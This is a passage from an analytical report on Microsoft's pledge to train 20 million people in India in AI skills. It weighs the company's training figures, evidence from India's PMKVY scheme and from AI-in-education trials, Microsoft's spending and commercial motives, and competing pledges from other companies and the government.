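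The June snapshot is more puzzling. Its total of 5.42 million and its count of 115,000 people with jobs or better livelihoods are both lower than the figures from seven months earlier, though running totals shouldn't fall. Microsoft gives no starting date for the snapshot, but the count can hardly go back to the launch of ADVANTA(I)GE India in February 2024, since the company's totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to 8 million.

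Microsoft may have removed duplicates or applied a stricter test. It may also have left some training out of the snapshot, which covers its social-responsibility work in India. The larger total could include the free courses that Microsoft offers to companies under the ADVANTA(I)GE name. Or the snapshot may cover only the 12 months to 30 June, the end of Microsoft's financial year.

Whether Microsoft is on pace to meet the pledge depends on what the 5.42 million figure covers. If it counts everyone trained since January 2025, the recorded total did not grow in the first half of 2026 and was about 1.6 million people behind an even pace. If it covers a single year, Microsoft was training people almost twice as fast as it needs to.

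The August announcement makes the single-year explanation less likely, because Microsoft would have little reason to repeat 5.6 million if it had a much higher total to report. But it may have reused an old paragraph. Microsoft doesn't always update these figures. For example, the page with the June snapshot still gives the goal as 10 million, more than six months after the company doubled it.

If Microsoft trained nobody in 2026, it could still reach the target by training 3.6 million people a year from 2027 to 2030, or 5 million a year if the count started from zero. It reported training more than 5 million in 2025.

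### Who checks the numbers?

Microsoft hasn't named an outside body that verifies its Indian totals. The key reports in its *Reports Hub* cover topics such as the environment, digital security and the company's finances, but none is devoted to training. Its worldwide impact summary gives how many nonprofits Microsoft has funded and how many people it has provided with clean water and sanitation, but not how many it has trained.

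The government can check some of the training because it runs many of the institutes and websites involved. For example, Microsoft had described more students as trained than the government counted as graduates of the year-long vocational course. Without that count, outsiders would have had no reason to ask what Microsoft meant by "trained."

Short courses run by nonprofits, colleges and companies probably supply most of the total, but most of these courses seem to have no comparable public count. Microsoft could make its figures much easier to check by publishing how many different people took each programme, how long the course usually lasted and how many finished. An auditor could then phone a random sample of a few thousand learners and ask whether they had taken the course, how long it lasted and whether they had taken any others.

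## What evidence is there that such training helps people?

Short AI training can change how people use AI, but there is little evidence that it leads to jobs, higher pay or better results for pupils. No independent evaluation of ADVANTA(I)GE India or Microsoft Elevate appears to be public. The available evidence is one figure from the company and studies of other programmes, some of them similar to what Microsoft plans.

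### Microsoft's 125,000 jobs and opportunities

In December 2025 Microsoft wrote that its Indian training programmes had "enabled over 125,000 individuals with jobs or entrepreneurial opportunities". That is about 2.2% of the 5.6 million people it said it had trained since January.

The share is small, but many of the learners weren't looking for work. Chen said the people trained in 2024 included civil servants, who already have jobs, and college students, some of whom may not need one for years. If only 500,000 of the 5.6 million had been job seekers, 125,000 would be a quarter of them, but Microsoft hasn't published the actual number.

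Microsoft hasn't defined an "entrepreneurial opportunity". The phrase could cover a new business with paying customers, a small loan or an introduction to a possible buyer. The company also didn't say how long the jobs lasted or whether they had anything to do with AI.

The figure also lacks a comparison group. If 100,000 of the 125,000 people would have found work without Microsoft's help, the training made the difference for 25,000. But the total also leaves out anyone who used the training to keep a job or earn a promotion, so it doesn't show whether the training succeeded. The high placement rate at the Indore vocational institute lacks a comparison group too.

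### The record of India's own skills scheme

The government's flagship skills scheme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), shows what can go wrong when a training programme counts people in the millions. *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, covers the scheme's first three phases, from 2015 to 2022. The scheme certified 11 million people in that time. About half had taken a course, typically of 200 to 600 hours. The scheme assessed and certified the others' existing skills without training them.

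The scheme recorded job placements only for people who had taken a course:

| Phase | Certified after a course | Placed in work | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2015 | 1.33 million | 223,000 | 16.7% |
| Second, 2016–20 | 4.04 million | 2.06 million | 51.1% |
| Third, 2021–22 | 245,000 | 33,000 | 13.5% |
| Total | 5.61 million | 2.32 million | 41.3% |

PMKVY's courses were much longer than a one-day class and were meant for unemployed people and those who had dropped out of school or college, so the gap between 41% and 2.2% doesn't show that Microsoft teaches badly. Most people who completed PMKVY's courses had no recorded placement, even though the courses were meant to lead to jobs. The ministry blamed economic uncertainty after Covid-19, while the auditors pointed to weak planning and the enrolment of people who didn't meet the entry requirements.

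Even the 41% is doubtful. Training providers in the scheme received the last part of their payment only if they placed people in work, which gave them a reason to invent placements. In Kerala, the auditors asked three companies about 49 people whom two providers claimed to have placed with them. The companies had hired five, and had not issued the appointment letters and wage slips for the other 44. The state recovered about 2.2 million rupees and blacklisted the providers. A check of 49 claims can't show how common such fraud was across India, but it suggests that placement certificates are weak evidence unless someone confirms them with the employer.

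Self-employment was even easier to claim, since the proof was a letter from the trainee. Self-employed tailors alone made up 10% of all placements. Any count of "entrepreneurial opportunities" is similarly hard to verify.

The auditors also emailed and texted 4,330 people who had earned certificates to survey them, but more than a third of the emails failed to arrive and only 171 people replied. Of those replies, 131 came from a single shared address or from addresses belonging to training providers. In the second and third phases, the bank details for 94.5% of participants were blank or consisted of zeros or similar entries. The ministry said it didn't need these details because it paid people through accounts linked to their national identity number. But by October 2024, more than a third of participants in those phases still hadn't received the 500 rupees the scheme owed them.

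Only 13% of course batches since 2018 complied with the rules on biometric attendance, according to PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary*. In the part of the scheme that certified workers through their employers, agencies submitted the same photographs as evidence of different sessions, and one inspector had supposedly visited sites in several states on the same day.

Like PMKVY, Microsoft depends on reports from many outside organisations. PMKVY had attendance rules and inspections, but its records were still too poor for its own auditors to find the people it had trained. Nothing published suggests that Microsoft's partners have invented learners or jobs.

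PMKVY's managers also responded to a large target by choosing a cheaper way to meet it. In June 2018 they cut the target for centrally run courses from 3.95 million people to about 3 million and raised the target for certifying existing skills from 4 million to 6.8 million. The main reason was money, though the ministry said it also wanted to reach the many workers without certificates. The scheme certified the existing skills of 5.1 million people during its second phase, well above the original target, so it could report impressive growth without teaching them anything. Microsoft has a similar incentive to choose cheaper ways of meeting its own target.

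The fourth phase of PMKVY introduced tracking of trainees for a year after certification. That should produce better records, but a placement rate alone won't show how many of them would have found work without a course.

### How many people finish

Indian programmes with regular classes seem to keep most of their learners. PMKVY certified about 80% of the people it counted as trained on short courses, although this leaves out anyone who dropped out before being counted. The technology company Capgemini has published figures that include dropouts for a programme teaching subjects such as Java programming and cloud computing. According to an independent assessment, Capgemini's *Digital Academy* (2025), 4,933 of the 6,019 people who enrolled between 2021 and 2024 completed their training and 1,086 (18%) dropped out.

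In the government's free online AI courses, by contrast, only 13% of those who enrolled earned a certificate, perhaps partly because people who enrol in such courses are less committed to begin with. Enrolment figures for taught and online courses therefore represent very different amounts of learning.

### A one-day course for teachers in Peru

The closest test of what Microsoft plans for Indian teachers took place in Lima in 2025. In *Not Faster, but Better*, Glave, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied 1,269 sixth-grade teachers at 390 public schools. Teachers at 196 randomly chosen schools were offered a day of AI training, a licence for Microsoft's Copilot and weekly follow-up on WhatsApp for eight months. Teachers at the other 194 schools served as the comparison group.

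The training day lasted eight hours, according to the trial's registration, *AI in the Classroom* (Lopez, Molina and Zarate, 2025). Teachers learned the basics of AI and how to use it responsibly, then practised tasks such as adapting a lesson plan for pupils at different levels, designing an assessment and writing to parents. Exam-preparation websites have described similar training in Delhi.

Teachers in the chosen schools used AI far more than teachers in the other schools. They also wrote markedly better prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI system) and were better at spotting weak answers. The evidence that their prompts improved is strong because the graders didn't know which teachers had taken the course, and the improvement also appeared on a marking scheme separate from the training. Older teachers, who had started furthest behind, gained the most.

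But the trial found no evidence that the training saved teachers time on any of their core tasks, and its estimates were precise enough to make a meaningful saving unlikely. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the trial, so hostility towards the company probably doesn't explain the result.

A study from Italy seems to contradict the Lima result. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* says that teachers in a network of Catholic schools reported spending 70% less time on administration when they used the company's Gemini assistant. Both studies relied on teachers' reports of how they spent their time, but the Lima researchers could compare those reports with ones from teachers who hadn't been offered the training. Google describes no such comparison, so the Lima result is the better guide to the effect of a short course. Both results could still be true, because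 administrative work may differ between the two countries.

The Lima trial tested the course, licence and messages as a package, so its results can't show what the training day would have achieved alone. This matters in India, where the amount of follow-up is still unclear. The researchers had also registered pupils' maths and reading scores as a main outcome, but the summary of their results doesn't include them. Writing better prompts is a real skill, but parents and governments pay for teacher training mainly in the hope that children will learn more.

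### Eight weeks with an AI tutor in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone did measure what pupils learned. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which the company ran with its partner Fab AI among 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. The two organisations randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini tutoring feature that asks pupils questions instead of just giving answers. Teachers used it in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini and then led a class discussion.

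Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in those classes than in the others. That is roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, and Google estimates that it equals more than a year of typical progress in a lower-income country. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The trial was fairly small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

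The trial didn't test whether training teachers in AI helps their pupils. Teachers in both groups took the same course of five to six hours. Only one group then used Gemini in class, so the difference in scores comes from the tool and the lessons built around it. The training may have been necessary for those lessons to work, but the trial included no untrained teachers for comparison.

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues found a similar effect in Nigeria, where six weeks of tutoring with Copilot raised secondary pupils' English scores by 0.23 standard deviations. They also tested the use of an AI tool. An Indian teacher who earns an AI credential and returns to a classroom without computers couldn't repeat this experiment or the one in Sierra Leone, where there was a device for every two pupils.

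In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who were already good at maths gained more from Gemini, and teachers said that weak reading and digital skills made the lessons harder. This is a concern for a programme that emphasises disadvantaged learners. Among the teachers in Lima, by contrast, those furthest behind caught up. This may be because the Lima course taught people how to use AI, while the pupils in Sierra Leone needed some skill in using it, and good reading, before they could learn maths from it.

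AI can also do harm when teachers use it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a study of 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in Turkey, Alp Sungu, Benjamin Lira and Angela Duckworth gave some teachers an AI teaching tool and compared them with colleagues who taught as usual. Kirschner writes in *Efficient ≠ Good* that producing text quickly "isn't the same as teaching well".

### Training and work

Research on workers gives little support to the idea that a short AI course leads to a better job. The most relevant study of earnings covers people in the United States who had lost their jobs. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), workers from occupations exposed to AI earned substantially more after retraining, but those who aimed for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than similar workers who chose more general training.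 The exact figure won't apply to India, where job training and the labour market are very different, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that AI is always the best subject for someone who needs work.

By contrast, a hiring experiment, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, found that AI skills help applicants. Both findings can be true, because employers may prefer an applicant with AI skills to an otherwise similar one without them, even if retraining for an AI-heavy occupation pays less than retraining for something else. That preference helps a learner only if the course is long enough to teach those skills or the employer accepts the certificate as proof of them.

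Examples of how other firms use AI may matter more to small businesses than lessons in using the software. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them had access to leading AI models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, but the researchers also showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups shown these examples found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. This supports Microsoft and Samhita's plan to collect small firms' experiences in a playbook, though a village shop has less money and fewer ways to reorganise than a technology start-up.

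Gains for individual workers don't necessarily lead to gains for the economy. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review of evidence from seven countries, not including India, found that workers report saving a few per cent of their hours with AI, but that these savings had not yet led to higher measured output, earnings or employment.

### Are short courses worth giving to millions of people?

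The best argument for broad, short training is that it can get people started quickly. Someone who has never used a chatbot may need only a few hours to find out what it can do, practise on a familiar task and see it make a mistake. If a six-hour course saved the learner ten minutes a week, it would save as much time as it took within 36 weeks. It could also give people the confidence to take a longer course.

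There is some evidence that brief teaching works for such limited aims. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a compulsory programming course at a North American university, where brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject with or without AI. How much AI helped depended on how well people could question it and check its answers. Their grades and earlier knowledge didn't predict the benefit. Anand and Idan recommend that employers provide short training in these skills. Their experiment doesn't show that a short course can teach them, but the results from Lima suggest that it can, at least with months of follow-up.

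The argument against such training is that most people may take the course and carry on as before. Google's researchers wrote that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays at around 5%. In the Sierra Leone trial, 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours, but their teachers had built the tool into lessons. *Using Low Tech Behaviorally Informed Solutions* (2025), a study of 1,872 teachers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, began from the observation that teachers have structured lesson materials but make little use of them day to day.

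*How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) found that schoolteachers' ratings of their own AI knowledge didn't match their results on an objective test. A course that makes people more confident without making them better at checking AI's answers could leave them worse off, particularly if they use AI to draft official letters or advise pupils.

On this evidence, short courses make the most sense for people who have a device and regular work they can use AI for, such as teachers and office staff. The case is much weaker for unemployed people, who may need a trade, better English or an introduction to an employer more than a short AI course. For them, the hours and money might do more good in fewer, longer courses. A good evaluation would measure the effects on each group separately.

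### What a good evaluation would measure

Microsoft could compare people who take a course with similar people who haven't yet had the chance, without refusing anyone training. It can't train two million teachers at once, so it could draw lots to decide which schools start in 2027 and which in 2028, then compare the two groups before the second begins.

The tests should require learners to do a task, such as writing a prompt or finding the errors in an AI-written answer, and the markers shouldn't know who took the course. The tests should also be held months later. The programming students in North America took a second test, on paper and without AI, about six weeks after their lesson. Usage records would help too, as they did in Lima, because a person can pass a test and never open the software again.

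Real use can differ from what a course prepares people for. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) used more than 17,000 chatbot messages to study an online AI course for 87 university teachers. As the title indicates, the teachers tested their chatbots in ways that didn't match how people later used them. An evaluation that stopped at the end of the course would have missed this.

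Beyond these common measures, the right outcome to track depends on the learner. For job seekers, it is whether they have work and what they earn after six months and a year, confirmed with a sample of employers. *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), a Swiss trial that runs until 2028, is a useful model. University of Zurich researchers are giving brief AI training to pupils at randomly chosen schools, then following their apprenticeship applications, their performance in mock interviews and what they do after leaving school. For officials, the outcome might be how quickly and accurately they handle requests from the public. For teachers, it should include hours worked and what their pupils learn.

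None of this would require testing millions of people. The Lima researchers designed their trial to detect a change in pupils' scores of less than 0.08 standard deviations, under a third of the gain in Sierra Leone. They needed 390 schools, about 0.2% of the number of schools Microsoft wants to reach in India.

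## What does Microsoft spend and gain, and how does its target compare with others?

Microsoft plans to spend $17.5 billion in India from 2026 to 2029 on data centres, training and running costs. Its announcement gives no separate figure for training, so outsiders can't calculate its spending per learner. In return, the company may gain customers, skilled workers and goodwill with the government. Its target of 20 million people is larger than the current Indian pledges of IBM, Amazon, SAP, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google combined, but the Indian government has promised to train people at a faster pace.

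### How the sums fit together

| Sum | Place and period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Global South, to the end of the decade | The whole five-part programme |
| $17.5 billion | India, 2026 to 2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, skilling and running costs |
| $3 billion | India, to the end of 2026 | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Over $8 billion | Global South, one fiscal year | Data centres |
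| Over $2 billion | Global South, one fiscal year | Grants, donated technology, training and discounts |

Some of these sums overlap. Brad Smith said at the summit that the $50 billion for the Global South included the $17.5 billion for India, according to Deccan Herald (2026), so India accounts for about a third of it. The $3 billion that Microsoft announced in January 2025 is separate from the $17.5 billion and brings the Indian total to $20.5 billion.

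Smith and Crampton didn't explain how they arrived at $50 billion, but they may have multiplied the last fiscal year's spending by five. Microsoft spent more than $8 billion that year on data centres serving the Global South and more than $2 billion on schools, nonprofits and skills there, or roughly $10 billion in total. If so, "on pace" means only that Microsoft expects to keep spending at about the rate it had reached before the summit.

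Besides new buildings, the Indian sum also pays for what Microsoft calls "ongoing operations". This appears to include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in India, many of whom develop products for customers around the world. Microsoft would have had to pay most of them anyway. The money covers only the years up to 2029, while the training target runs to 2030.

### Why nobody can work out the cost per learner

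If Microsoft spent 1% of the $17.5 billion on training and had 14.4 million people left to train, it would spend about $12 on each. At 10%, it would spend about $122. The lower amount would suit a self-paced online course, while the higher one might pay for several days of group teaching.

The $2 billion figure doesn't narrow the range because it covers the whole Global South, and Smith and Crampton did not give India's share or separate the cost of training from donated technology and discounts. They also didn't explain how Microsoft values a discount. Suppose a school pays $20 for software that normally costs $100. Microsoft could record a contribution of $80, although another copy costs it very little to supply and the school might never have paid the full price. The school would still benefit from the cheaper software, but the $80 would not be money spent on teaching.

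Even a published budget would leave out part of the cost, because government institutes provide classrooms and instructors for the year-long vocational course, and nonprofits use their own staff to find and teach learners. Microsoft's spending per person could look very low because others were paying for the most expensive part of the training.

Still, a small share of Microsoft's investment would be large compared with India's public spending on AI. The government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the whole IndiaAI Mission, according to the Press Information Bureau. One percent of Microsoft's $17.5 billion would equal roughly 15% of that budget.

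### What Microsoft may gain

Microsoft needs customers for its data centres. When it doubled the training target in December 2025, it also announced new cloud services for Indian businesses and public bodies. Companies are more likely to buy these services if their staff know how to use them, so training can help Microsoft sell them. The 3,000 small firms in the 60-day programme that Business Today described are also potential customers.

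Microsoft's main cloud rivals also combine data centres with training. Amazon (2025) said it was on track to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud and AI infrastructure by 2030. Google has announced $15 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Microsoft's sum is the largest, but it includes training and running costs, so the comparison is rough.

Beginners may be valuable to Microsoft because many people keep using the first AI assistant they learn. Microsoft faces strong competition for them from OpenAI, which reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February (OpenAI, 2026). India is also OpenAI's largest student market (Dhruvaraj, 2026). A class that uses Copilot introduces Microsoft's assistant to people who might otherwise try only ChatGPT. Microsoft can also earn money from OpenAI's technology, which it sells through Azure and uses for the new features on the labour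 ministry's platforms.

The smaller number of people who take technical courses may be worth more to Microsoft. Smith and Crampton wrote that India's developer community on GitHub had grown by more than 26% a year since 2020 and that the annual rate had recently passed 36%. They also mentioned the community's readiness to use GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India’s AI Potential* (2026) reported that Nadella said in September 2026 that India could lead the world in developers by 2030.

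Microsoft and its customers also need people to hire. The company has more than 23,000 engineers in ten Indian cities and its largest research and development lab outside the United States, according to Rediff's *Microsoft India President On AI's Future And Investment In The Nation* (2026). Few people will become engineers after a one-day class, but businesses that buy Azure or Copilot also need office staff who can use them.

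Goodwill with the government is harder to value. Two ministers, including Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised Microsoft in its announcement of the larger target. Good relations could help the company when ministries choose cloud suppliers or write rules for AI and data. That is a plausible motive for the training, but it isn't evidence that the government has promised anything in return.

Microsoft's commercial interest does not make the training less useful to learners. It gives the company a reason to teach skills that people will use, which a purely charitable donor might lack. But it also favours training office workers, who are more likely to buy software, over villagers without a computer, and it favours lessons on Microsoft's own products.

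Some of the courses are more closely tied to those products than others. The year-long course teaches Python as well as Power BI, and the class for civil servants in Uttar Pradesh covered ChatGPT as well as Copilot. AI Skills Yatra offers whole courses on Copilot. Much of what people learn about writing prompts or checking answers will work with any assistant, but knowing where to find a function in Power BI is less useful to someone whose employer uses a different program.

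### The risk of depending on one supplier

Some critics worry more about who controls the technology than about what people learn. In *Microsoft's AI investment*, an opinion piece for the South African outlet Business Report, Maluleke asks "whose AI, built on whose data, governed by whose rules" poorer countries will get. Maluleke works for a consultancy on the BRICS+ countries, which include India, and accepts that Microsoft is partly subsidising access that the market wouldn't provide. But Maluleke argues that company money can't replace public investment, and that countries should insist on AI trained on local data and accountable to local regulators.

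Maluleke also compares the money for the Global South with Microsoft's worldwide data-centre investment, which the article puts at roughly $80 billion in a year, more than half of it in the United States. By that figure, the Global South received about a tenth of the total. However, Maluleke understates the future annual amount by spreading the $50 billion over ten years, although Microsoft's deadline is the end of this decade.

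Training probably adds less to India's dependence on Microsoft than cloud contracts do. An official who has learned to write prompts in Copilot can use the same skill in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Moving e-Shram away from Azure would be much harder, because the labour ministry would have to transfer the records of millions of workers and rebuild features that rely on Microsoft's AI service. The two kinds of dependence can reinforce each other, though, because a department whose staff know only Microsoft's tools has another reason to renew its contract.

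Microsoft's main reply is that customers can keep control of their data. Its Sovereign Public Cloud lets Indian organisations enforce their own policies on data held in Azure. Its Sovereign Private Cloud lets them run Microsoft's software in their own or a partner's data centre, even without a connection to the company's wider network. Microsoft also promised to process Copilot prompts and answers within India "under normal operations". Smith and Crampton add that customers keep their intellectual property.

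They also argue that poorer countries could hardly pay for the data centres, internet connections and electricity they need without foreign investment. To build trust in such investment, 16 companies from 11 countries, including Microsoft, have formed the Trusted Tech Alliance and agreed to five shared principles. Prokerala's *India's AI dividend must reach everyone* reports that Nadella stressed national sovereignty and control over knowledge at a forum in Seattle in September.

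These replies address concerns about where data is kept and who can use it better than they address dependence on Microsoft. A ministry that runs Microsoft's private cloud in its own building still relies on the company for software and updates, and would have to pay to switch suppliers. The phrase "under normal operations" also allows exceptions, which could matter most in a crisis.

Using several suppliers would give India more protection, and the government already does this for civil-service training. Google's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) says Google Cloud provides the infrastructure for the iGOT Karmayogi platform. By July more than 17 million government employees had joined the platform, which offered 218 courses on AI and other new technologies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026). Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And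 OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October to help train officials through it. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft are all American, so the arrangement makes India less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on American technology.

### Other training pledges

The table lists the main current pledges to train people in India.

| Organisation | People | Deadline | Group |
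|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 million | 2030 | People in India, including two million teachers |
| Indian government | 10 million | August 2027 | Young people |
| IBM | 5 million | 2030 | Students and adult learners |
| Amazon | 4 million | 2030 | Government-school students |
| SAP | 2 million | 2030 | People in India, including students and SAP employees |
| Salesforce | 1 million | 2030 | Learners across India |
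| OpenAI | Up to 1 million | – | Teachers |
| Google | Over 400,000 | About December 2027 | Teachers in Maharashtra |

Three of the largest company pledges came in December 2025. Amazon announced its target on 4 December, Microsoft doubled its own on the 9th and IBM announced its target on the 19th. The timing suggests that the companies were competing for attention, or at least responding to the same demand for AI training before the February summit.

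The pledges cover different subjects. IBM's includes cybersecurity and quantum computing as well as AI, according to The Week's *IBM to skill 5 million Indian youth in AI Cybersecurity and Quantum* (2025). Amazon promises schoolchildren "AI literacy and career awareness" through lessons, experiments, career tours and teacher training. It counts adults separately, and says it has trained 6.2 million people in India in cloud skills since 2017. Its cloud business, AWS, also aims to train 160,000 young people with the National Skill Development Corporation, according to Organiser's *Scaling India’s AI Talent Pool* (2026).

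SAP reported that it had reached roughly 13% of its target, or about 260,000 people, by October 2026, according to Rediff's *SAP's Ambitious Plan To Upskill 2 Million Indians In AI By 2030* (2026). Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships, announced its target in June, according to IANS's *India to power AI talent pipeline as Salesforce targets 1 million learners* (2026).

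OpenAI plans to help "up to 1 million teachers" use generative AI, according to Srinivasan in *OpenAI Academy India launched by OpenAI and IndiaAI Mission*, so training far fewer would still fit the wording. The company has put more emphasis on giving people access to its software. It announced more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for Indian universities in February, and OHeraldo's *OpenAI Offers 500,000 Free ChatGPT Licences in India* describes a larger offer for teachers and students at government schools and technical colleges. A licence lets someone practise, which Microsoft's learners also need, but it doesn't teach them anything by itself.

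Google has the smallest target in the table, but its plan is more specific than Microsoft's plan for teachers. It will first train selected teachers, who will then train others across Maharashtra over 18 months, with materials in Marathi, Hindi and English, the Free Press Journal reported. That is about 270,000 teachers a year in one state, compared with the 400,000 a year Microsoft needs across India. Google also has a commercial interest. The training is free, but officials said the programme would promote the use of Google's AI tools in teaching.

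The government's pledge is the most demanding in the short term. In his Independence Day speech on 15 August 2026, Modi said "we will work to provide AI skills training" to 10 million young people over the next year, quoted in The Pioneer's *Modi unveils AI skilling push for one crore youth* (2026). That is more than three times the 2.9 million people a year Microsoft probably needs to train. Business Standard's *PM Modi announces AI training for 10 million youth* (2026) called it a sharp expansion of existing efforts. Some of the 10 million may also count towards Microsoft's target, because the company and the government run courses together.

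A short course could make such a number possible. The government already offers YUVA AI for All, a free introduction to AI in 11 Indian languages, and hopes to reach 10 million citizens with it, according to the Press Information Bureau. It takes 4.5 hours, according to *India powers up nationwide AI literacy with Yuva AI*. But Vaishnaw expected only 1 million learners in the first year, as reported in Free Press Journal's *YUVA AI FOR ALL*. At that rate, reaching 10 million would take ten years.

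### The target beside India's workforce

India's labour force is roughly 600 million people, so 20 million would be about 3% of it. The true share will be smaller because some of the people Microsoft trains are still at school or college. All the pledges in the table add up to about 43 million people, or 7% of the labour force, even if nobody is counted in more than one.

These shares don't show how many workers need AI training. More than two-fifths of India's workers are in farming, where few jobs involve a computer. Twenty million people would be about 6% of the other 340 million or so workers.
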